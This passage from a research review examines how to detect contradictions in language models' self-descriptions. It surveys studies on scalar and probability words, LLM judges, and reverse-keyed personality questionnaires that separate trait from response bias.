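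Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, collected 121 weak and strong pairs from four studies of human readers and sorted them into five grades by how readily people infer that the stronger word doesn't apply. Cho then compared the internal activations of four open models (Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo) for sentences such as these:

- Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun.
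- All pets prefer to sleep in the sun.
- Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun.

Cho counted a model as excluding the stronger word if the "some" sentence was closer to "not all" than to "all". This was rare in every model. However, earlier tests of embeddings showed that wording heavily affects similarity, and "some pets" differs from "all pets" by one word but from "not all pets" by more. Cho acknowledges that the measure may not match how people would interpret the models' output.

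Cho also changed the activations directly. With h as the activations for the weak sentence and v as the direction from "all" to "not all", the new activations are

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Using the same α for every pair moved the sentences strongly towards "not all", but it erased the differences between pairs. The rank correlation with the models' original preferences was between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho used a larger α for pairs in the higher human grades, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models encode graded differences between pairs. That seems too strong, because the human grades determined how hard to push each pair.

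The result from using one α for every pair still suggests that a detector should not apply one rule to all weak and strong words. Even the human grades are uncertain, since Cho says "warm" rarely suggests "not hot" but puts the pair in the second-highest of the five grades.

### Intensity words as numbers

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* tests whether differences in wording lead to differences in action. Its author, Daniel Tabach, told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "drastically", to describe how much more. The model had to answer with a number for the share of their time that should go to innovation. In most of the 6,620 runs, the prompt stated the current share.

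When the prompt didn't state the current share, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a median of 50%. "Moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly". The stronger words produced 60% to 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" at the top. The model therefore distinguished weak words from strong ones but not weak words from each other. If the model uses these words as loosely when it describes things, a score such as semantic entropy could rise because the model alternates between "slightly" and "somewhat" while meaning the same thing.

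When the prompt included the current share, that starting point affected the answer more than the word did. With a current share of 0% or 5%, strong words led to a share about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. At 50% the difference was 5 points, and at 75% the answer was 80% for all ten words. This is partly sensible, since a share that is already high has less room to increase, but it means a detector can't determine the size of a change from the word alone.

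Near the limit, small differences in wording affected whether the model changed the share at all. From a starting share of 89%, the model usually went up to about 91% when the word was "drastically", but made no change in 29 of 30 runs when it was "dramatically".

The experiment covers one model and one kind of request. Tabach didn't compare the model with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as interchangeable. The experiment also didn't include a request without an intensity word, and the model might choose 50% whenever someone asks for "more".

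### Probability words

Probability words are easier to test because they have an obvious unit. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions stands for. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave percentages similar to people's for most of them.

They also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase to describe that probability, then asked it in a separate query to turn the phrase back into a number. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

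Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model's answers take only k different values, each value has to cover a stretch of the scale about 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so

smallest average error = 25/k

GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, which gives a minimum of about 1.7 points. So the stronger models are consistent enough to keep "likely" and "unlikely" well apart, at least when the words appear alone.

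A conflict detector needs the range of probabilities that each word allows, rather than a single number per word. The models gave "possible" an average of 51%, compared with 37% for people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people use or interpret the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. An event with a 20% chance is both possible and unlikely, but a detector that replaced each word with its average would compare two very different numbers and wrongly report a conflict.

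These ranges also depend on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe.

Models may also use a word for different amounts than people do. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people most often used "most" for 91–100% of a group, while instruction-tuned models most often used it for 51–60%. Both uses fit the literal meaning, "more than half". But a detector based on typical human use might wrongly report a conflict if a model said that most users liked a feature and later said that 55% did.

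Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people interpret phrases such as "likely" with how often a model was right when it used each one. They combined published human ratings of 115 expressions, then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers to science questions. The human and fitted values were 0.85 and 0.36 for "very likely", and 0.66 and 0 for "likely".

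These numbers depend on whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, so they don't show that it takes "likely" to mean "impossible". A model could use "very likely" the same way every time and still be overconfident. The fit also seems to have had too little data, because "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly the same value. Duan and colleagues are right that a human scale may not predict a model's accuracy, but a reader who compares two of the model's statements will still interpret the words by that scale.

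### Inferences between probability words

Detecting conflicts also requires working out which claims follow from which. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no prompts. In a typical prompt, the model is told that someone will probably be at a party and must answer whether it is true that they might be there. The table gives the average accuracy across all models for the inferences most relevant to conflicts.

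| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | Might | Yes | 74.3% |
| Must | Probably | Yes | 63.3% |
| Probably | Not probable that it won't happen | Yes | 57.8% |
| Might | Probably | No | 44.7% |
| Probably | Certain | No | 68.3% |

The third inference is the closest to conflict detection. A model that rejects it treats "She will probably come" and "She probably won't come" as compatible. Accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although the two negations in the conclusion may have made the inference harder to follow.

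Many models favoured one answer regardless of the question. Qwen3 0.6B, the most extreme example, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones when the question had no negation. To keep such a model from scoring well, Hasan and colleagues use a "competence floor":

floor = the lower of (accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The best was Gemma 4 31B with 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57.

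These scores probably understate what the stronger models can do. Half of the main questions contain a negation, such as "Does it not follow that...?", which makes the reply "no" ambiguous. It could mean "No, it doesn't follow", but the scoring counts it as a claim that the inference is valid. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences, and Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time for valid ones and 87% for invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Even so, only ten models did better than chance on both kinds of inference when the questions had no negation, so a small model is a risky choice for a detector.

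### False alarms and misses

The experiments suggest six ways for a detector to go wrong. The statements in the table are invented.

| Failure | Two statements by a model | The detector's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: different strength | "I enjoy poetry" / "I love poetry" | Treating the weaker word as excluding the stronger |
| False alarm: different comparison class | "I answer slowly" (for a search tool) / "I answer quickly" (for an expert adviser) | Using one threshold for both |
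| False alarm: middle position | "I'm far from shy" / "I stop short of being outspoken" | Leaving no room between shy and outspoken |
| Miss: opposition spread over a phrase | "I'm decisive" / "I go back and forth until someone picks for me" | Looking only for pairs of opposite words |
| Miss: gradual drift | "This fund is safe" / "This fund is risky", after many small changes of wording | Comparing each remark only with the one before |
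| Miss: hedged claims | "I'd probably tell you if your plan was bad" / "I'd probably keep that to myself" | Assuming that "probably" makes the claims compatible |

The false alarms about strength and middle positions follow fairly directly from the results for weak and strong words and for "not tall". The evidence on comparison classes is better for people than for models. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, used ratings from native English speakers of how well phrases like "recently" and "long time ago" fit six kinds of past event. They described the ratings with two curves, one for the event and one for the phrase. If an event happened t minutes ago,

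p = Φ(t/s), and fit = e^(−(p − m)²/(2w²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m and w are numbers that depend on the phrase, and s is the event's time scale, which was about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and 4.4 years for getting married. One day after the event, these formulas give "long time ago" a fit of 0.96 out of 1 for brushing one's teeth, and "recently" a fit of 0.86 for getting married. A detector that used a single threshold for "recently" would badly misjudge one of these events.

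A detector that compares only neighbouring remarks can miss drift, such as the essay ratings' shift from "excellent" to "poor". Flagging every small difference wouldn't solve this, because even GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average in the test of probability words.

A contradiction check can drop hedged claims before it compares any statements. The check in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) first uses a model to extract factual statements from a chatbot's reply, with instructions to ignore opinions and subjective claims. These instructions could remove most self-descriptions, as could a similar exemption in *Mind2Dialogue*.

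The tests provide the least evidence about opposition expressed across a whole phrase, because nearly all of them use single words or short fixed expressions. A model could do well on them and still miss the conflict between "is decisive" and "goes back and forth".

### Can a language model judge recover the context?

The best approach available is probably to have a capable language model judge the statements in context, without fixed thresholds. It can infer from the conversation that "slowly" referred to search tools and "quickly" to expert advisers, so the statements are compatible. Judges in earlier tests found more conflicts when they were given the whole dialogue. The main alternative, an entailment classifier, has serious weaknesses. The one in *LegalWiz* found 81.6% of the self-contradictions in legal documents, but only 37.3% of its reports were correct.

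There is less evidence that judges handle degree well. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna decide which of two answers to a question was more specific, which resembles deciding whether "scarlet" or "red" is the stronger claim. The model agreed with the human labels on 73.5% of 200 pairs, and on 75.3% of the 162 pairs that people could rank. Some of the disagreements may be on pairs where people would also differ, but a recent model evidently doesn't make such comparisons reliably.

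Accuracy can also depend on whose statements the judge is reading. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), judges compared accounts of what the speakers in a dialogue believed with a reference account. In one dialogue that the researchers checked by hand, 72.5% of the discrepancies Claude Sonnet 4 identified in its own account were correct, compared with 52.4% in accounts written by people. For two other models judging their own accounts, the figures were 79.1% and 87.6%.

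*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asked 13 models to explain how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true, and found that longer reasoning was associated with less success. For a detector, reconciling statements too readily is just as much of a problem as failing to reconcile them. Almost any two self-descriptions can be reconciled by supposing that one is about work and the other about leisure, so a judge that looks for context should accept an explanation only if the conversation supports it.

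If the two statements come from separate conversations, the context may be missing. A tester could ask the model what it was comparing itself with, but the model might invent a comparison that makes its answers consistent. A model acting as the judge may also interpret words differently from how it uses them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports asymmetries between how well models judge language in context and how well they produce it. A model might therefore write "good" when it could have said "excellent", but as a judge take "good" to exclude "excellent".

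A direct test of a judge would use pairs of graded statements that several people had labelled as conflicting, compatible or unclear. It would repeat each pair with different comparison classes, and include phrases as well as single words. None of the experiments described here does this. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) provides some of the material for such a test, since it compares models with people on scales between opposites, such as cheap and expensive or dangerous and safe. Questionnaires about traits like outspokenness avoid part of the difficulty by supplying a scale, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

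## Questionnaires with oppositely worded items

Personality questionnaires usually measure each trait with items worded in opposite directions. In the questionnaire Meyer and colleagues gave to language models, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Psychologists call the first item forward-keyed because agreeing with it raises the neuroticism score, and the second reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score.

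In 1932, the psychologist Rensis Likert suggested that half of a questionnaire's items should refer to the opposite end of the trait (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*). Researchers can then distinguish people who answer honestly from people who agree with everything. These reverse-keyed items also help to place people on the scale. Someone who rejects an item about being sociable may be shy or merely average, and an item about shyness can separate the two.

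For the same reason, paired items can expose a conflict in a model's description of itself. A model that strongly agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" has given answers that are hard to reconcile, though neither statement contains a "not". We can detect this conflict without knowing how anxious the model is, or whether it can be anxious at all. A program can do so by comparing the numerical answers, without embeddings or an entailment classifier, because the questionnaire's author has already decided which items oppose each other.

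### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that each answer has three parts: the respondent's trait, a response bias and random noise. Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. If m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the bias and ε the noise, then

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Let F be a respondent's mean answer to the forward items and R the mean answer to the reverse items. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

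F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), m is 3. The table works through some invented answers.

| Mean on items like "I worry about things" | Mean on items like "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
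| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The model that answers 4 to both sets of items gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, because its answers cancel out. Its bias is +1, meaning it answers one point too high whichever way an item is worded. A tester could therefore make this model look anxious, with a score of 4, by using only the forward items, or calm, with a score of 2, by using only the reverse items and reverse-scoring them.

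### How models compare with people

Meyer and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire that measures five broad traits. Each trait has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items, such as 33 forward and 27 reverse for neuroticism. The researchers tested 46 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 proprietary models. They compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people.

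For each trait, they correlated the respondents' forward means with their reverse means. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with high forward means then have low reverse means, and positive if respondents differ mostly in bias, which moves both means in the same direction.

| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
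| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

These correlations also show how much of the variation comes from bias. Leaving noise aside, the two means have a covariance equal to the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. If ρ is the correlation, it follows that

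share of variation due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, the share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations are slightly lower but still positive for every trait, ranging from +0.55 to +0.74.

Some models answered too high and others too low, so the bias wasn't just agreeableness from being trained to please users. Each model's bias was also fairly stable, at least within one questionnaire, so it wasn't random noise. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes it.

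Larger models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. But their mean scores on forward and reverse items were still positively correlated, unlike people's. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range.

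Part of the paper's case for this is weak because it compares each model with the "average human", whose answers are the averages of everyone's answers. Averaging removes noise and cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so the average human looks more consistent than most individuals are. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and by that measure the proprietary models were close to ordinary people on two of the five traits. The paper tested only ten proprietary models, all from the first half of 2026.

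### The same result without negation

Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, as in "I do not like being the center of attention". A model that overlooked the "not" would seem to agree with both ends of the scale when it had only misread one item. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The change in the correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.08, depending on the trait.

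The result hardly changes when the items contain no negations, so misread negations can't explain it. This is the study's most important check for anyone interested in pairs like "I am outspoken" and "I keep my opinions to myself".

The check doesn't show that models fail to recognise opposites, though. In the main test, each item came in a new conversation, so a model never had to compare "I worry about things" with "I keep my cool". Diera and Scherp distinguished antonyms from other word pairs almost perfectly using Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations. A model like that could probably identify the two items as opposites if it saw them together and still answer 4 to each when it saw them separately.

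### How reliability coefficients hide the conflict

Psychologists usually check whether a questionnaire's items belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient. They first turn the reverse-keyed answers around, so that a high number always means more of the trait. If k is the number of items and r the average correlation between them, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Response bias can produce an alpha above 0.7, the level usually considered acceptable, as easily as a trait can. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that a tendency to agree raises the correlations among all the items. If every item is forward-keyed, models that tend to agree score high on all of them and models that tend to disagree score low, as if the items measured a shared trait.

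Suppose that models differ only in bias and that their answers to any two items have a correlation of 0.6. After the reverse-keyed answers have been turned around, a forward item and a reverse item have a correlation of −0.6. For a ten-item questionnaire, this gives:

| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

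If the models differed only in the trait, alpha would be 0.94 in every row. A questionnaire with one reverse-keyed item in ten can have an excellent alpha even when it measures only bias. The answers to the reverse-keyed item conflict with the rest, but the nine forward items outweigh it.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, most of them about risk-taking. The average correlation between items was 0.61 when few or none were reverse-keyed, and close to zero when about half were. Alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 in the first group and fell as low as −0.52 in the second. Across all 29, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people).

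The problem also occurs in the behavioural tasks, not just in self-descriptions. In one task, respondents choose between lotteries, and the riskier lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A model that prefers option B regardless of the odds will look adventurous on some choices and cautious on others.

Meyer and colleagues also varied how they questioned the models with downloadable weights. Some versions included the preceding items in the prompt, and others reversed the order of the answer options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Including the earlier items therefore didn't eliminate the conflicts, so it is harder to excuse them on the grounds that each answer came from a separate conversation.

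### Saying "yes" to opposite questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for response bias in models' answers to questions about legal texts. In one version of a question, the model had to say whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Five models answered every version of each question, each time in a new conversation.

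In English, all five models chose the second option ("void" in this example) more often when it became "no" in the plain yes-or-no version, with increases of 31% to 203%. In the version with "disagree", "no" means that the clause is valid, yet four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had originally chosen the second option. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

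However, the comparison for "disagree" uses the wrong baseline. A consistent model would say "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it originally chose "valid", which is the first option. All five models said "no" less often. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally chose the first option 2,915 times but said "no" to the "disagree" version 1,390 times. A tendency to reject the proposed claim, however the question is worded, fits the English results better than a tendency to say "no".

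Braun's counts also show direct conflicts. If a model answered "yes, I agree" to 2,279 of the 3,394 English questions and "yes, I disagree" to 2,004, it must have given both answers to at least 2,279 + 2,004 − 3,394 = 889 questions.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" to both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 682 |
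| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 0 |

Four of the models must have both agreed and disagreed with the same claim on at least 20% to 30% of the questions. GPT-4o must have said "no" to both versions of at least 59 questions. Some of these conflicts may be due to chance, because the models' answers varied randomly between runs. The models are also old, and the questions were about contracts and other legal texts rather than about the models themselves.

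The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the kind of question. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on Swedish medical questions, though newer models did so less. A tester therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's answers.

### A questionnaire written for models

Some items in human questionnaires, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model because they assume a body and a social life. If no answer to an item is true, the model's answer depends mostly on which numbers it tends to choose, so the bias might come partly from the items.

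*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this possibility with statements about what models do. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, wrote 60 multiple-choice scenarios and 240 statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half of the statements are reverse-keyed. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis, which groups items that receive similar patterns of answers, sorted 100 of the statements into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

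Alpha ranged from 0.930 to 0.974, and the same five traits emerged when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs. But the mismatch between self-description and behaviour already mentioned for nine of these models also appeared across all 25. Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of the models' answers to ordinary requests, and had three language models rate all 2,500 answers. The people's ratings correlated with the language models' ratings at 0.51 on average, so the differences in behaviour were measurable. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. Even a model's description of itself as verbose was a poor predictor of how many words it wrote.

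The high alphas don't rule out response bias either. Although about half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, the final scoring key counts all the statements for a given trait in the same direction. For example, agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items lowers the responsiveness score, and agreeing with any of the 10 boldness items raises the boldness score. So a model's habit of agreeing or disagreeing would look like a trait, as in the first row of the table on alpha.

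Some items scored in the same direction conflict with each other. One responsiveness item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", while another describes following a user's instructions exactly as stated, even when a different approach seems better. One boldness item describes stating things plainly without qualifying language, and another describes adding reminders that individual situations differ. A model that agrees with both items in either pair gets a more extreme score, and the scoring does not flag the conflict.

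Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the alphas, and the study contains a clear example. The 25 models also took the BFI-44, a short personality questionnaire for people. Alpha for extraversion was 0.932 with only the forward items but 0.167 with all the items. Contreras then used only the forward items for the rest of the analysis, which raised the alpha but removed the items that had revealed the problem.

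*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) develops another questionnaire for models and reports that a measure of the tendency to agree correlated at 0.44 to 0.64 with one of the two main scales. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models directly how they would behave in a described situation, and their answers correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, though most of this seemed to come from knowledge about AI assistants in general rather than about the particular model. Forcing a choice between opposite statements would prevent a model from agreeing with both, but the choice could still be inaccurate.

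### When two opposite answers are compatible

Meyer and colleagues' formulas treat reverse items as mirror images of forward items. Elek and colleagues argue that reverse items often aren't, because many opposite words are contraries, which can both be false. If a man of average height honestly answers 2 to both "I am tall" and "I am short", the formulas give him a bias of −1. If he answers 4 to both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", they give him a bias of +1.

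Elek and colleagues consider it inconsistent to agree with both "I am tall" and "I am short", because the two words belong to the same scale. Many pairs of questionnaire items don't share a scale so clearly. "I worry about things" is about how someone feels, while "I keep my cool" is mostly about how they behave under pressure. A surgeon who lies awake before an operation but is calm during it could reasonably answer 4 to both. Answering 5 to both is harder to defend, but still possible for someone who worries a great deal but shows little of it.

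When people answer the same items, the correlation between their forward and reverse means is −0.82. It would not be this low if worrying and keeping one's cool were generally compatible, because people who agreed with one would often agree with the other. So most people treat the two sets of items as opposites, and models' answers differ from theirs.

The human baseline isn't perfect, because people vary a lot in neuroticism while the models' estimated traits cluster around the midpoint. Models near the midpoint might also differ in how strictly they apply words. A lenient model would accept two opposite descriptions and a strict one would reject both, which would produce the same positive correlation as response bias. Comparing the models only with people who are also near the midpoint would be a fairer test.

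People also contradict themselves fairly often when measured this way. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study that worded the same content positively and negatively. Agreement between the two versions ranged from 0.35 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* advises against using reverse-keyed items at all, partly because they confuse people. A tired person has to think harder about "I am fit" than about "I am tired", because they have to deny the first statement.

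Elek and colleagues would keep reverse-keyed items, but they want researchers to check whether the two items in each pair are really incompatible before blaming the respondent for inconsistent answers. They concede that they have no direct evidence yet of how much the wording matters. A survey of Chinese readers in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that it can matter a great deal. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who gave inconsistent answers to at least two of five pairs of items about self-esteem, which would have removed 139 people, 27% of the sample. Without one particular pair, 95 of them would not have met the threshold for exclusion, so the researchers suspected the wording of that pair rather than the respondents.

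### Judging a single pair of answers

Response bias can explain most of the variation between models without any model contradicting itself. Suppose three models are all very calm, with a neuroticism of 1.5, and have biases of −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Their forward means are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7, and their reverse means are 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7. The forward and reverse means have a correlation of +1, and bias accounts for all of the variation. But each model's answers are consistent, because it gives low ratings to statements about worrying and high ratings to statements about keeping its cool.

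Developers may train their models towards similar personalities, which would be a harmless explanation for some of the variation Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias. It can't explain most of their results, because the models' estimated traits would then cluster near the calm end of the scale rather than the middle. Still, the 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so the size of a single model's bias is a better guide to whether its answers conflict.

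A single pair of answers is also a noisy measure of bias. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate of bias from one forward and one reverse item has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a model with no bias could easily answer 4 to both. With the 33 forward and 27 reverse neuroticism items, the standard deviation falls to 0.13, and an estimated bias of +1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

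Gemma 3 27B's responsiveness score in Contreras's questionnaire implies that its average answer to the 29 items was about 4.5, close to "strongly agree". Some of those items conflict, so the model probably agreed with both items in at least one conflicting pair. But it could have rejected a few items and still reached that average, so a tester would have to check the answers to each pair to be sure.

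A tester who wants to know whether one model's answers conflict should therefore repeat both items, preferably with the answer options in different orders, and check how many people agree with both. If few people do and the model does so consistently, the answers probably conflict. Meyer and colleagues suggest instead reversing the labels on the answer scale for half of the items, though nobody has tested this yet. The bias towards high or low numbers would then push half of the scores up and the other half down, and the tester wouldn't have to write opposite statements. This would help to measure the trait, but the tester could no longer directly compare the answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".
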